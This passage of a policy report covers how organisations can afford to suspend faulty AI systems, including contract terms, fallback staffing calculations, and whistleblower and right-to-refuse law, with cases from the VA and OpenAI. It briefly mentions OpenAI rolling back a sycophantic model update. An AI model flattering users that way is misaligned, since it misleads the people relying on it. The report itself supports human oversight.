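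Some of the costs that worry managers don't belong in S, the cost of stopping. A minimum payment is due whether or not the system runs. The money for connecting the system to the organisation's records has already been spent, although the cost of reconnecting it later does count. A manager may still resent paying for both idle software and the people replacing it from the same budget. A fee per case instead encourages stopping, because the customer saves money as soon as the system stops.

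Fear of breaching the contract may also be exaggerated, since a customer who has to pay for software does not necessarily have to use it. However, some contracts set minimum volumes or forbid using a competitor, and a duty manager cannot work through a long contract late at night. A lawyer should check the terms when the organisation buys the system and record in the suspension plan whether suspending it would breach them.

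The most serious obstacle is that people may no longer be able to do the work without the system. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions of the sepsis model without sending alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on the models for patient care. These hospitals included Michigan, which had managed without the alerts in 2020.

An organisation can also overestimate what it would lose by suspending a system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. If staff ignore most of a tool's output or already know what it contains, S may be small.

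### Why the supplier hesitates too

A supplier that suspends a system for everyone also disrupts the customers for whom it works well. Suppose that 200 customers could each claim €20,000 for a week without service, so a suspension would cost the supplier €4 million. If the system is faulty, leaving it running would cause €50 million of avoidable harm, of which the supplier expects to pay a fifth, or €10 million. The supplier will then suspend the system only if the probability of a fault exceeds 40% (4 / 10), whereas the threshold would be 8% (4 / 50) if it counted all the harm.

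Customers can make suppliers less reluctant to suspend a system by waiving claims for losses from any suspension that the supplier orders in good faith for safety reasons. Customers then bear those losses, and the supplier may be tempted to describe an ordinary breakdown as a safety measure. The waiver should therefore apply only if the supplier describes the suspected fault in writing and sets a date for reporting its findings.

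A supplier can instead warn its customers and let each one decide. This suits products like Epic's, whose performance varies from place to place. One health system needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the revised model, while another needed 37. But the supplier's lawyers may fear, as they do with outside reviews, that a claimant could use the warning in court.

### What has ended public systems in practice

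Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that government bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They found 61 cases by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020. In 31 cases the system was already in use, in nine it ended after a pilot, and in three it ended during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the police may never have used. Most cases had more than one cause.

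| Factor in the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

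Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. Few cases involved procurement or supplier withdrawals, which suggests that contracts have seldom made it easy for public bodies to stop using a system. However, the count includes only cases with a public record, so it could easily miss agencies that quietly let a contract expire.

Ethical concerns featured far more often in Chappidi and Singh's more recent count of abandoned systems, probably in part because they searched a repository of incidents and controversies. The large number of doubts about effectiveness is encouraging for buyers, because they can test effectiveness on their own records. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside evaluation of PRECOBS, a crime prediction system, during its trial. The findings contributed to the state's decision not to go ahead.

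### Contract terms that make stopping easier

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template for public bodies that buy AI systems. Using them is voluntary, and they do not represent the Commission's official position. They cover, at least in part, three of the five terms a buyer needs.

| What the buyer needs | What the EU clauses provide |
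|---|---|
| A right to suspend without penalty | A stop button and freedom to disregard outputs, but nothing on penalties |
| Logs and performance data | The supplier keeps logs; real-time access is optional; the buyer can audit once a year and after major changes |
| Notice of known faults | The supplier must correct any breach of the clauses and inform the buyer |
| Fair payment during a suspension | Nothing |
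| Help with restarting | Nothing specific |

The contract should let the buyer suspend the system over any reasonable safety concern, without having to prove a fault. It should also state that a suspension does not count against the buyer's minimum volumes or cost the buyer a discount. Without such terms, the buyer may pay a penalty for suspending the system.

Buyers should choose the optional real-time access to logs. Under the standard wording, the supplier hands the logs over only when the contract ends, which is too late for someone investigating a complaint while the system is in use. The clauses also leave the required accuracy blank, and a buyer should fill it in with figures it can check itself. The audit terms are stronger, because the buyer may publish the conclusions and the supplier gets no fee for its help if the audit finds that it has broken its obligations.

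The duty to report faults begins when the supplier has "reason to consider" that the system breaches the clauses. A buyer could add a reporting deadline and require the supplier to pass on serious faults that other customers report. Buyers also need to warn suppliers, and EU law already obliges deployers to inform the developer of certain risks.

Payment during a suspension is harder to settle fairly. A supplier that is always paid in full has little reason to hurry, but if raising a concern stops the fee, a buyer who regrets the purchase can invent one. One compromise is to halve the fee during the investigation, then refund the buyer in full for that period if the system was at fault, or pay the supplier the other half if it was not. For the restart, the contract should require the supplier to explain the cause, provide test results and keep the previous version available. OpenAI could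 reverse its sycophantic update quickly because it still had the previous version.

The current version of the EU model clauses dates from February 2025. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells says the update is minor and its official commentary gives little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. That is a serious gap for an organisation that may need to suspend a system, because fees and penalties are usually in the main contract.

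US federal buyers may get stronger powers over a narrower range of systems. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, drafted a clause that would let the government test an AI system at any time. The government could also suspend the system if the contractor failed to meet a set of "Unbiased AI Principles", according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). As drafted, the clause would also override conflicting terms in the supplier's contract, making it harder for the supplier to use those terms to penalise an agency for a suspension.

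*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the revision that GSA published on 17 June. According to PubKGroup, the revised clause applies to large language models that process government data, with exceptions for models embedded in commercial products. It would not cover a conventional scoring tool such as the sepsis model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision also protects trade secrets, caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning and requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it ends a contract for cause. This delay is reasonable as long as the agency can keep the system off in the meantime. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause,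 GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers.

A single hospital or town council may not be able to get any of these terms from a dominant supplier. Its best chance is to ask before it signs, preferably together with other buyers who want the same wording.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Suits | Main weakness |
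|---|---|---|
| Manual process | Work that staff still do regularly | Too few people, or people out of practice |
| Older version | A fault that arrived with an update | May share the fault or perform worse |
| Second supplier | Work that is too large to do by hand | May depend on the same underlying model |
| Reduced service | Work in which some cases can wait | Staff have to identify the urgent cases |

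The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study kept calculating the original model's scores in the background after they switched to the revised model. An organisation that does this can compare the two every day and go back quickly, although in this case the original model was weaker.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses keep a redundant system that can switch immediately to another model. Customers who lost two Anthropic models overnight in June 2026 would have needed one. A buyer should ask both the main and backup suppliers which model their product uses, since two products built on the same model would both stop if it became unavailable.

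### Working out whether a stop is affordable

Suppose a benefits office receives 600 applications a day, of which 120 are urgent. A caseworker has 360 minutes a day for casework and needs 5 minutes per case with the AI tool or 20 minutes without it. The office therefore needs 3,000 minutes of casework a day with the tool, or nine caseworkers, and 12,000 minutes without it, or 34 caseworkers. The manager may conclude that stopping the tool is impossible, because the office can't find 25 more trained caseworkers overnight.

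However, the office only has to replace part of the service. Its nine caseworkers can complete 162 cases a day by hand, enough for all 120 urgent ones. The others have to wait. The table shows what happens if the suspension lasts ten working days and any extra staff stay on to clear the backlog.

| Extra caseworkers | Cases completed per day by hand | Backlog after ten days | Working days to clear it with the tool back |
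|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162 | 4,380 | 91 |
| 6 | 270 | 3,300 | 7 |
| 25 | 612 | 0 | 0 |

Six extra people make the stop manageable, mainly by clearing the backlog after the restart. The original nine can handle only 48 cases a day on top of new arrivals, while fifteen can handle 480. If staff take the non-urgent cases in order, the longest wait is about seven working days. The wait grows with the length of the suspension, so an office that promises an answer within ten working days could keep the tool off for about 14.

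If each extra caseworker costs €250 a day, six of them cost €25,500 for the 17 days. If suspending a faulty tool would prevent €500,000 of harm, the office should suspend it once the probability of a fault reaches 5.1%, or somewhat higher if the office also counts the harm to applicants from waiting. If the contract also freed the office from €20,000 in fees during those ten days, the threshold would fall from 5.1% to 1.1%.

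These figures assume that a case takes 20 minutes without the tool. If caseworkers are out of practice and need 30 minutes, the original nine complete only 108 cases a day, and some urgent applicants have to wait too. The office can check by switching the tool off for half a day every few months and timing the work. The drill should include recently hired staff, who may never have handled a case without the tool, and it should use only the forms, logins and data that would still work if the supplier's servers were down. A second caseworker should then check a sample of the decisions, because caseworkers may work fast enough but still make more mistakes than the tool.

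## Protecting people who report harm or refuse to continue

A tested fallback makes it easier for an organisation to stop a system, but the caseworker or engineer who asks for the stop may still lose their job for it. The law gives the broadest protection to people who report a danger. It protects people who refuse to keep using a system in some circumstances, and gives almost no protection to those who switch it off without permission.

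### Reporting, refusing and switching off

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming that person in retaliation. These laws don't require anyone to stop the AI system, and the whistleblower usually has to keep working with it in the meantime.

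The right to refuse comes mainly from workplace-safety law, which legislators wrote with physical dangers in mind. The leading American case, *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), began in a factory where a maintenance worker had fallen to his death through a wire screen high above the floor. Less than two weeks later, two colleagues refused an order to work on the screen. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that forbids such punishment if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative and has no time to call in an inspector. The worker must also, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the problem. The court noted that the regulation does not let workers force the employer to remove the hazard or clear other people from the area.

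The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has a similar rule in its Convention 155. The European Union's 1989 directive on safety at work goes further by letting workers take appropriate steps to protect other people when danger is serious and imminent and they can't reach their supervisor. The employer may not penalise them for doing so unless they were careless or negligent.

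| Rule | Whose safety counts | What the worker may do |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation upheld in *Whirlpool* | The worker's own | Refuse the task |
| ILO Convention 155, Article 13 | The worker's own | Leave the dangerous situation |
| EU Directive 89/391, Article 8 | The worker's own and, in an emergency, other people's | Leave, or act to avert the danger if no supervisor can be reached |

Under any of these rules, a warehouse worker could probably refuse to work beside a robot that had just struck someone. The rules do not protect a caseworker who refuses to send out a computer-generated debt, or a recruiter who refuses to use a discriminatory hiring tool, because a wrong debt or a discriminatory hiring decision does not endanger the employee's own life or health. These harms are financial or social, and they fall on other people.

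The night nurse in the earlier triage example has a better case under the EU directive, because the tool might be sending a critically ill patient to the back of the queue while the manager is asleep. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat. A British appeal tribunal held that the "other persons" a worker may protect under a similar national rule can include members of the public. A court might well treat a dangerous medical tool in the same way, but a nurse can't be sure of that when deciding whether to refuse to use it.

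Some laws also protect employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. California and Illinois protect employees in general, and federal law protects government staff. New York's Labor Law 740 is broader because it also protects employees who refuse to take part in a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Where the law protects only refusal to do something illegal, an employee may have to risk their job on a disputed point of law. Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, but a compliance officer who refused to apply it in 2016 would have had to argue against a department that defended it for another three years.

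The employer's own rules matter most for someone who switches off a system. Without stop authority, the employee has disobeyed an instruction and interrupted a service, and the employer can treat this as misconduct even if the system turns out to be faulty. The EU's emergency rule is a narrow exception. Written stop authority protects the employee as well as the public because it makes switching off the system part of the job. It should also cover honest stops that prove needless, since the employee can't know in advance whether a stop will turn out to be necessary.

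### The Veterans Affairs case

Legal protection can work slowly even for someone with a lot of data, as a recent American case shows. In October 2020 a technologist named Oguntade joined the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to help shorten the wait for decisions on disability benefits. He was a Presidential Innovation Fellow, part of a programme that brings outside specialists into government. The VA expected its Claims Attributes API, an AI tool for classifying claims, to take three to five days off each decision and save $1.5 million in labour (Santiago, 2026, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*).

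Oguntade tested the tool and found that it was making wrong predictions. His analysis of 716,000 claims indicated that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | He tells his supervisor that the claimed gains do not match the data |
| April 2021 | He publishes a blog post about the problems, with the VA's approval |
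| After the post | The VA puts a new version into use with the same classifier inside |
| May 2021 | He takes his concerns to the chief technology officer |
| July 2021 | The chief technology officer recommends ending his contract; a day later, the VA withdraws the tool |
| 7 July 2021 | The VA removes him, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful" |
| 22 September 2026 | A federal appeals court revives his case |

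The VA said it withdrew the tool because its model probably did not reduce waiting times. Oguntade's finding was stronger, that the tool made them longer, but even the VA's finding meant the tool was probably not serving its purpose. Veterans benefited from the withdrawal, whatever the reason for Oguntade's removal.

A federal employee who alleges retaliation first complains to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates. If that office closes the case or fails to respond, the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over federal employment, and then to a court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* explains that the board can order a remedy if the employee proves that a protected report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main one. The agency can still win by showing, with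 clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

Oguntade did not get that far, because the board dismissed his appeal at the outset for lack of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction requires allegations that would amount to a valid claim if they were true. The Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Oguntade v. MSPB*. Santiago quotes the court's view that his reports were "detailed and facially well-supported". They could qualify as reports of gross mismanagement, a category that excludes ordinary disagreements about policy. The VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year, and the court thought that resuming use of the unmodified tool on live claims could plausibly be an error "not debatable among reasonable people".

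The court decided only that the board had to hear the case. It did not find that the VA retaliated or that the tool delayed claims. The two events in July 2021 happened close together, which supports Oguntade's account, but the end of a project can also be an ordinary reason to end the contract of someone who worked on it. The board will have to resolve this more than five years after he left.

He may not need to prove that his analysis was right. In an unrelated case, the Federal Circuit (2025) described the test as whether a disinterested observer, with the facts the employee knew or could readily find out, would reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing. An employee who is mistaken about a tool can therefore still be protected, but only if the evidence, and not just personal conviction, reasonably pointed to wrongdoing.

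One judge agreed with the result but cautioned in a concurring opinion that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting to reduce its backlog. This concern is fair because an agency that fears a lawsuit over every failed pilot may stop running pilots. But Oguntade's complaint was about what the agency did after the results came in, and the judge also noted that the agency seemed not to have responded to reasonable attempts to raise concerns. The VA could have run the tool on copies of old claims, or on a small share of new ones with a date for reviewing the results.

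The body that will now hear the case has become less independent, because a president can remove the people who judge whether the president's own departments have retaliated. In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, and a day later it declined to hear a dismissed board member's appeal, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports.

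The VA still relies on automation for claims. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports that employees blame a tool meant to speed up claim reviews for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Those employees have the same legal protection Oguntade had, and they can see how long he has waited for it to help him.

### Exit agreements and a disputed dismissal at OpenAI

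Oguntade could invoke a law that covers gross mismanagement, but it applies only to government employees. Staff at private AI companies have had much less legal protection.

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to disparage it. He refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if the threat was never carried out, it could still work, because departing employees had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not act on it.

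In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, support a culture of open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after those routes failed.

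A dispute in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a company has retaliated. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. The company says that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, say that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. The timing fits her account, but it is also consistent with the company's. An employee with a genuine safety concern may also have committed misconduct, and a company can use genuine misconduct as an excuse to retaliate.

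Neither side's word settles such a case, so the rules of proof can decide it. If she had to prove that her objections were the real reason for the dismissal, she would need evidence of what the decision-makers were thinking, such as their emails. Under a contributing-factor rule like the one for federal employees, it can be enough to show that the official knew about the report and that the dismissal followed soon after. The burden then shifts to the employer, which has to produce its evidence of the misconduct and show that it would have dismissed anyone else for it.

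### How the whistleblower laws compare

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given whistleblower protection to some staff of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. New York and Illinois have whistleblower laws that cover employees in any industry. The EU has protected whistleblowers in many fields since its 2019 directive, and since 2 August 2026 Article 87 of the AI Act has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

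No US federal law specifically protects AI workers who report harm. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August. They also mention the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower provisions.

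| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees of advanced-model developers whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with power over the issue |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Employer or government |
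| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and many individual contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body, normally after trying to alert the employer |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Supervisor, government agency or court |
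| EU directive with Article 87 | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, volunteers and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employer or authority; the public in limited circumstances |

The laws differ most in which dangers count. Under SB 53, the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Concerns about children using a chatbot's adult mode would rarely meet that test. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which has been in federal whistleblower law for decades and which courts have not limited to catastrophes.

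They illustrate the gap with the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body. Existing federal law might not have protected that person, because letting a test run with weak isolation may not have broken any law. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear a disaster on the scale described above, and the break-in, though serious, fell well short of that. The proposed federal act would fit this case much better.

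The EU directive covers far more people than SB 53, but it protects reports of breaches, not reports of danger alone. The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, so a worker who reports a harmful system before the relevant duty applies would need to identify another breach. For a benefits or hiring system, data-protection law is often the best option, since the directive also covers it.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might see a danger first. It may exclude an engineer who finds a problem outside their own area, or a contractor who tests the model. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law also doesn't protect a nurse or caseworker who uses an AI system, because their employer didn't develop the model. They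 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal activity.

| Law or proposal | Standard of belief | Remedies | Confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Court orders and legal fees; the employer must justify its action with clear and convincing evidence | Developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent a protected report |
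| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Employees cannot sign away their rights or be forced into private arbitration |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation | No specific rule |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Good faith | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and penalties | Employers may not forbid protected reports to government agencies |
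| EU directive with Article 87 | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer has to prove that it did not retaliate | Agreements cannot remove the protection |

Agreements like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo would have little force against a report to the authorities under SB 53 or the EU directive. Employees who speak to a journalist have less protection. The directive protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or be ineffective. SB 53 does not protect public disclosure, so a Californian employee whose report to the attorney general gets no response has no protected next step under that law.

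A remedy that comes five years late may not deter an employer from retaliating. Interim relief can matter more than the final award, because restoring someone's job within weeks keeps a person who understands the fault near the system and shows colleagues that reporting a problem doesn't end a career.

### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

Too few AI whistleblowers have come forward to be studied as a group, so Beri and Baker (2026) looked at other industries instead in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they recorded up to 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic work, which usually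 took between 90 minutes and three hours.

Some details were missing, so many results are ranges. The lower figure counts only cases where the sources are clear, and the higher figure adds all the unclear cases.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral reasons played a part | At least 87% |
| Someone retaliated | 57–67% |
| Reporting harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped the person's career | 17–30% |
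| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| Money played a part | 27% |
| The person sought anonymity | 13% |

Doubt that anyone would act seems to have deterred people about as often as fear of retaliation did. A law that only forbids retaliation does not remove that doubt. An organisation can reduce it by answering every objection in writing and by publishing anonymised examples of systems that it changed or suspended because of a report.

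Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside. This suggests that an employer often has the first chance to deal with a problem and loses it by not responding. At least 67% of the whistleblowers reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was ongoing and its end date was known. Those years include time before anyone discovered it, so the two figures don't show how long it continued after a report.

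Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low mainly because famous cases rarely involve anonymous people, and perhaps because people under severe stress make poor decisions about protecting themselves. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. This is part of their case for giving potential whistleblowers independent advice before they act.

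Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show the effect of offering money. To support financial rewards, Beri and Baker rely mostly on economic theory and on a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report.

All 30 people eventually got attention for what they had found. The study doesn't include people who reported and were ignored, or who never reported, and such people might have faced worse retaliation or none. Famous cases may also involve unusually harsh treatment, because that treatment helped make them famous. The figure of 57–67% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary employee who tells a manager about a faulty AI tool. The study is more useful as evidence of what troubled those who came forward. Its finding that they moved from internal to external channels matches earlier research on less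 famous cases.

### Where to take a concern

An employee with a concern about an AI system can take it to the employer, to an authority or to an independent adviser.

| Route | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | Reach someone who can suspend the system the same day | The employer is judging itself |
| EU AI Office's reporting tool | Start an investigation by an authority with power over the largest developers | Mainly concerns general-purpose models |
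| Independent advice service | Help the employee judge the concern and choose a safe route | Cannot investigate the system or order a stop |

Reporting internally is potentially the fastest route, and for a faulty scoring tool in a single agency it may be the only one that gets the tool suspended within days. The EU directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

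Three months suits a fraud investigation better than a case where an AI system is still harming people. In the earlier benefits example, where the harm was €100,000 a day, a three-month wait would allow about €9 million of harm. Hotline staff should therefore check whether the harm is still going on whenever they receive a report about an AI system. If it is, they should pass the report that day to the person with authority to stop the system, and investigate afterwards.

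The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with the Office without giving their name. An employee of a model developer can therefore report a problem without going through the company. Someone who works with a hospital's triage tool will usually need to report to a national authority instead, and may not know which one.

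An adviser can sort that out before the employee reveals anything. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, a public body that opened in 2016, keeps its advisers separate from its investigators, so a person can ask for help without starting an inquiry. For insiders at AI companies, the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, which puts their questions to outside experts without requiring confidential details. Karl Koch, who wrote the article on Congress with Sayidali and Ganz, founded the organisation.

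Technical advice is particularly useful with AI, since an employee may see one alarming output and not know whether it is a known quirk or a sign of danger. Beri and Baker suggest that a government whistleblower office could include an advice body to tell people whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. Such an opinion could later help the employee as evidence that the belief was reasonable at the time. But placing advisers inside the enforcement agency may deter some people from seeking advice, so the Dutch separation of the two is probably safer.

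### Trade secrets, mistaken reports and rewards

AI companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret. A leaked model file or a description of an unfixed security flaw could help criminals, and an employee could present a leak to a competitor as a warning. But an employee reporting to an authority can usually describe what a system did, when it happened and who knew about it without handing over such material. A US law of 2016 already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. It does not cover dangers that are legal, so a statute like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act needs a similar rule for reporting them.

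The objection is stronger against public disclosure, which can't be undone. The EU allows it mainly when official channels have failed or the danger is urgent. This seems reasonable, as long as those channels respond as quickly as the harm requires.

Mistaken reports waste investigators' time and can hurt innocent people, but they do less harm than mistaken stops because the system keeps running while someone checks. This is a good reason for the law to protect people who report a system more strongly than people who switch it off. Requiring people to be certain before they report would silence those whose partial evidence a manager needs to estimate p.

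Rewards could attract false reports from people hoping for money. Beri and Baker answer, drawing on work by the economist Yehonatan Givati, that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. The reasoning can be set out in a short calculation. Let F be the fine, t the probability that a company pays it after breaking the law, and f the probability that a company pays it because of a false report when it has obeyed. Let G be what the company gains by breaking the law. Obeying costs f × F on average, and breaking the law costs t × F − G. Obeying is therefore cheaper when:

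G < (t − f) × F

Suppose a company faces a fine of €100 million and a 30% chance of punishment for a real breach. If 1% of false reports succeed, the fine deters breaches that would gain the company up to €29 million. If 15% succeed, that limit falls to €15 million, because a company that expects punishment either way has less reason to obey.

An office that rewards people for reporting harm needs enough staff to sift the reports. The SEC, the regulator that fined Knight Capital, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects using their information. In its 2024 financial year, it received about 24,980 reports and made awards to 47 people. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift the reports, which would mean about 500 to 830 reports each per year. A new AI office that advertised rewards without hiring enough people could overlook its best reports.

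Money might also weaken moral motives, which were present in nearly all of the 30 cases. Beri and Baker report that the experimental evidence on this conflicts, but conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They suggest that AI whistleblowers may need an even larger share than the SEC pays, because they may be giving up very lucrative careers.

A reward set as a percentage of fines is worth little if the fines are small. The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. California does not pay whistleblowers a share of it, but even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, compared with the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk. And if an employee's early warning leads the company to suspend a system before it hurts anyone, there may be no fine, and so no reward. Anyone designing rewards for AI whistleblowers should therefore consider a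 fixed payment for warnings that lead to a justified suspension. Otherwise the scheme would pay people more for waiting until the damage is done. The SEC partly addresses this problem by reducing awards for unreasonable delay.

### What an employer can promise beyond the law

An employer can give the same protection to reporting harm, refusing to use a system and stopping one in its own policy, without waiting for US or EU legislation. It can also cover contractors and temporary staff as well as employees. The policy should protect anyone who acts on an honest and reasonable belief, whether or not the harm is physical or illegal. An employee who refuses to use a system should be able to do the work by the fallback method in the meantime, so that claimants or patients still get help.

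Promises of this kind are weakest when the people criticised also control the critic's career. In Oguntade's case, the chief technology officer who had received his complaint in May recommended ending his contract in July. An organisation can require someone outside that chain of command to approve any dismissal, non-renewal or demotion of anyone who has raised a concern in the past year. The reviewer should see the concern, the stated reason for the action and how the organisation has treated other people when the same reason applied. The review also protects the employer in a case like the disputed dismissal at OpenAI, because it records the evidence of misconduct before the argument becomes public.

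An auditor can check whether these protections work by identifying everyone who raised a concern about an AI system in the past three years and comparing their later appraisals, pay and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs. There will often be too few cases for statistics, but the auditor can read each file and telephone the people who left.

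## Legal duties to suspend a system and report incidents

An employer cannot opt out of a law the way it can go back on its promise to protect people who stop a system. Where the law obliges an organisation to suspend a harmful system, a manager no longer has to justify stopping it but does have to justify leaving it running.

The benefits manager in the earlier example suspends the software only if the probability of a fault is above 38%, partly because of the €300,000 penalty for a needless stop. If a new law required suspension whenever staff had good reason to suspect a serious risk, superiors couldn't easily punish the manager for obeying it. The penalty would then disappear, and the threshold would fall to 20%.

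Suppose also that ignoring the law would cost the manager €150,000 on average, whether or not the software turned out to be faulty. Leaving the software on then costs the manager p × €1 million plus €150,000, while stopping it costs €200,000. The threshold falls to 5%, close to the 4% at which the agency ought to act.

If ignoring the law cost more than €200,000, the manager would suspend the software whenever the facts met the legal trigger, whatever the value of p. The decision would then depend almost entirely on how lawmakers had worded that trigger. As with an organisation's own triggers, a good one would require more than a single complaint but less than proof of harm. A trigger that depends on what the organisation knows also gives managers a reason not to look for harm, so a law that requires suspension needs to require monitoring too.

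### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main duties to stop apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer of a high-risk system to make sure the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. If software that sends out ambulances stopped at a blank screen, that would not be a safe state unless dispatchers had another way to rank the calls.

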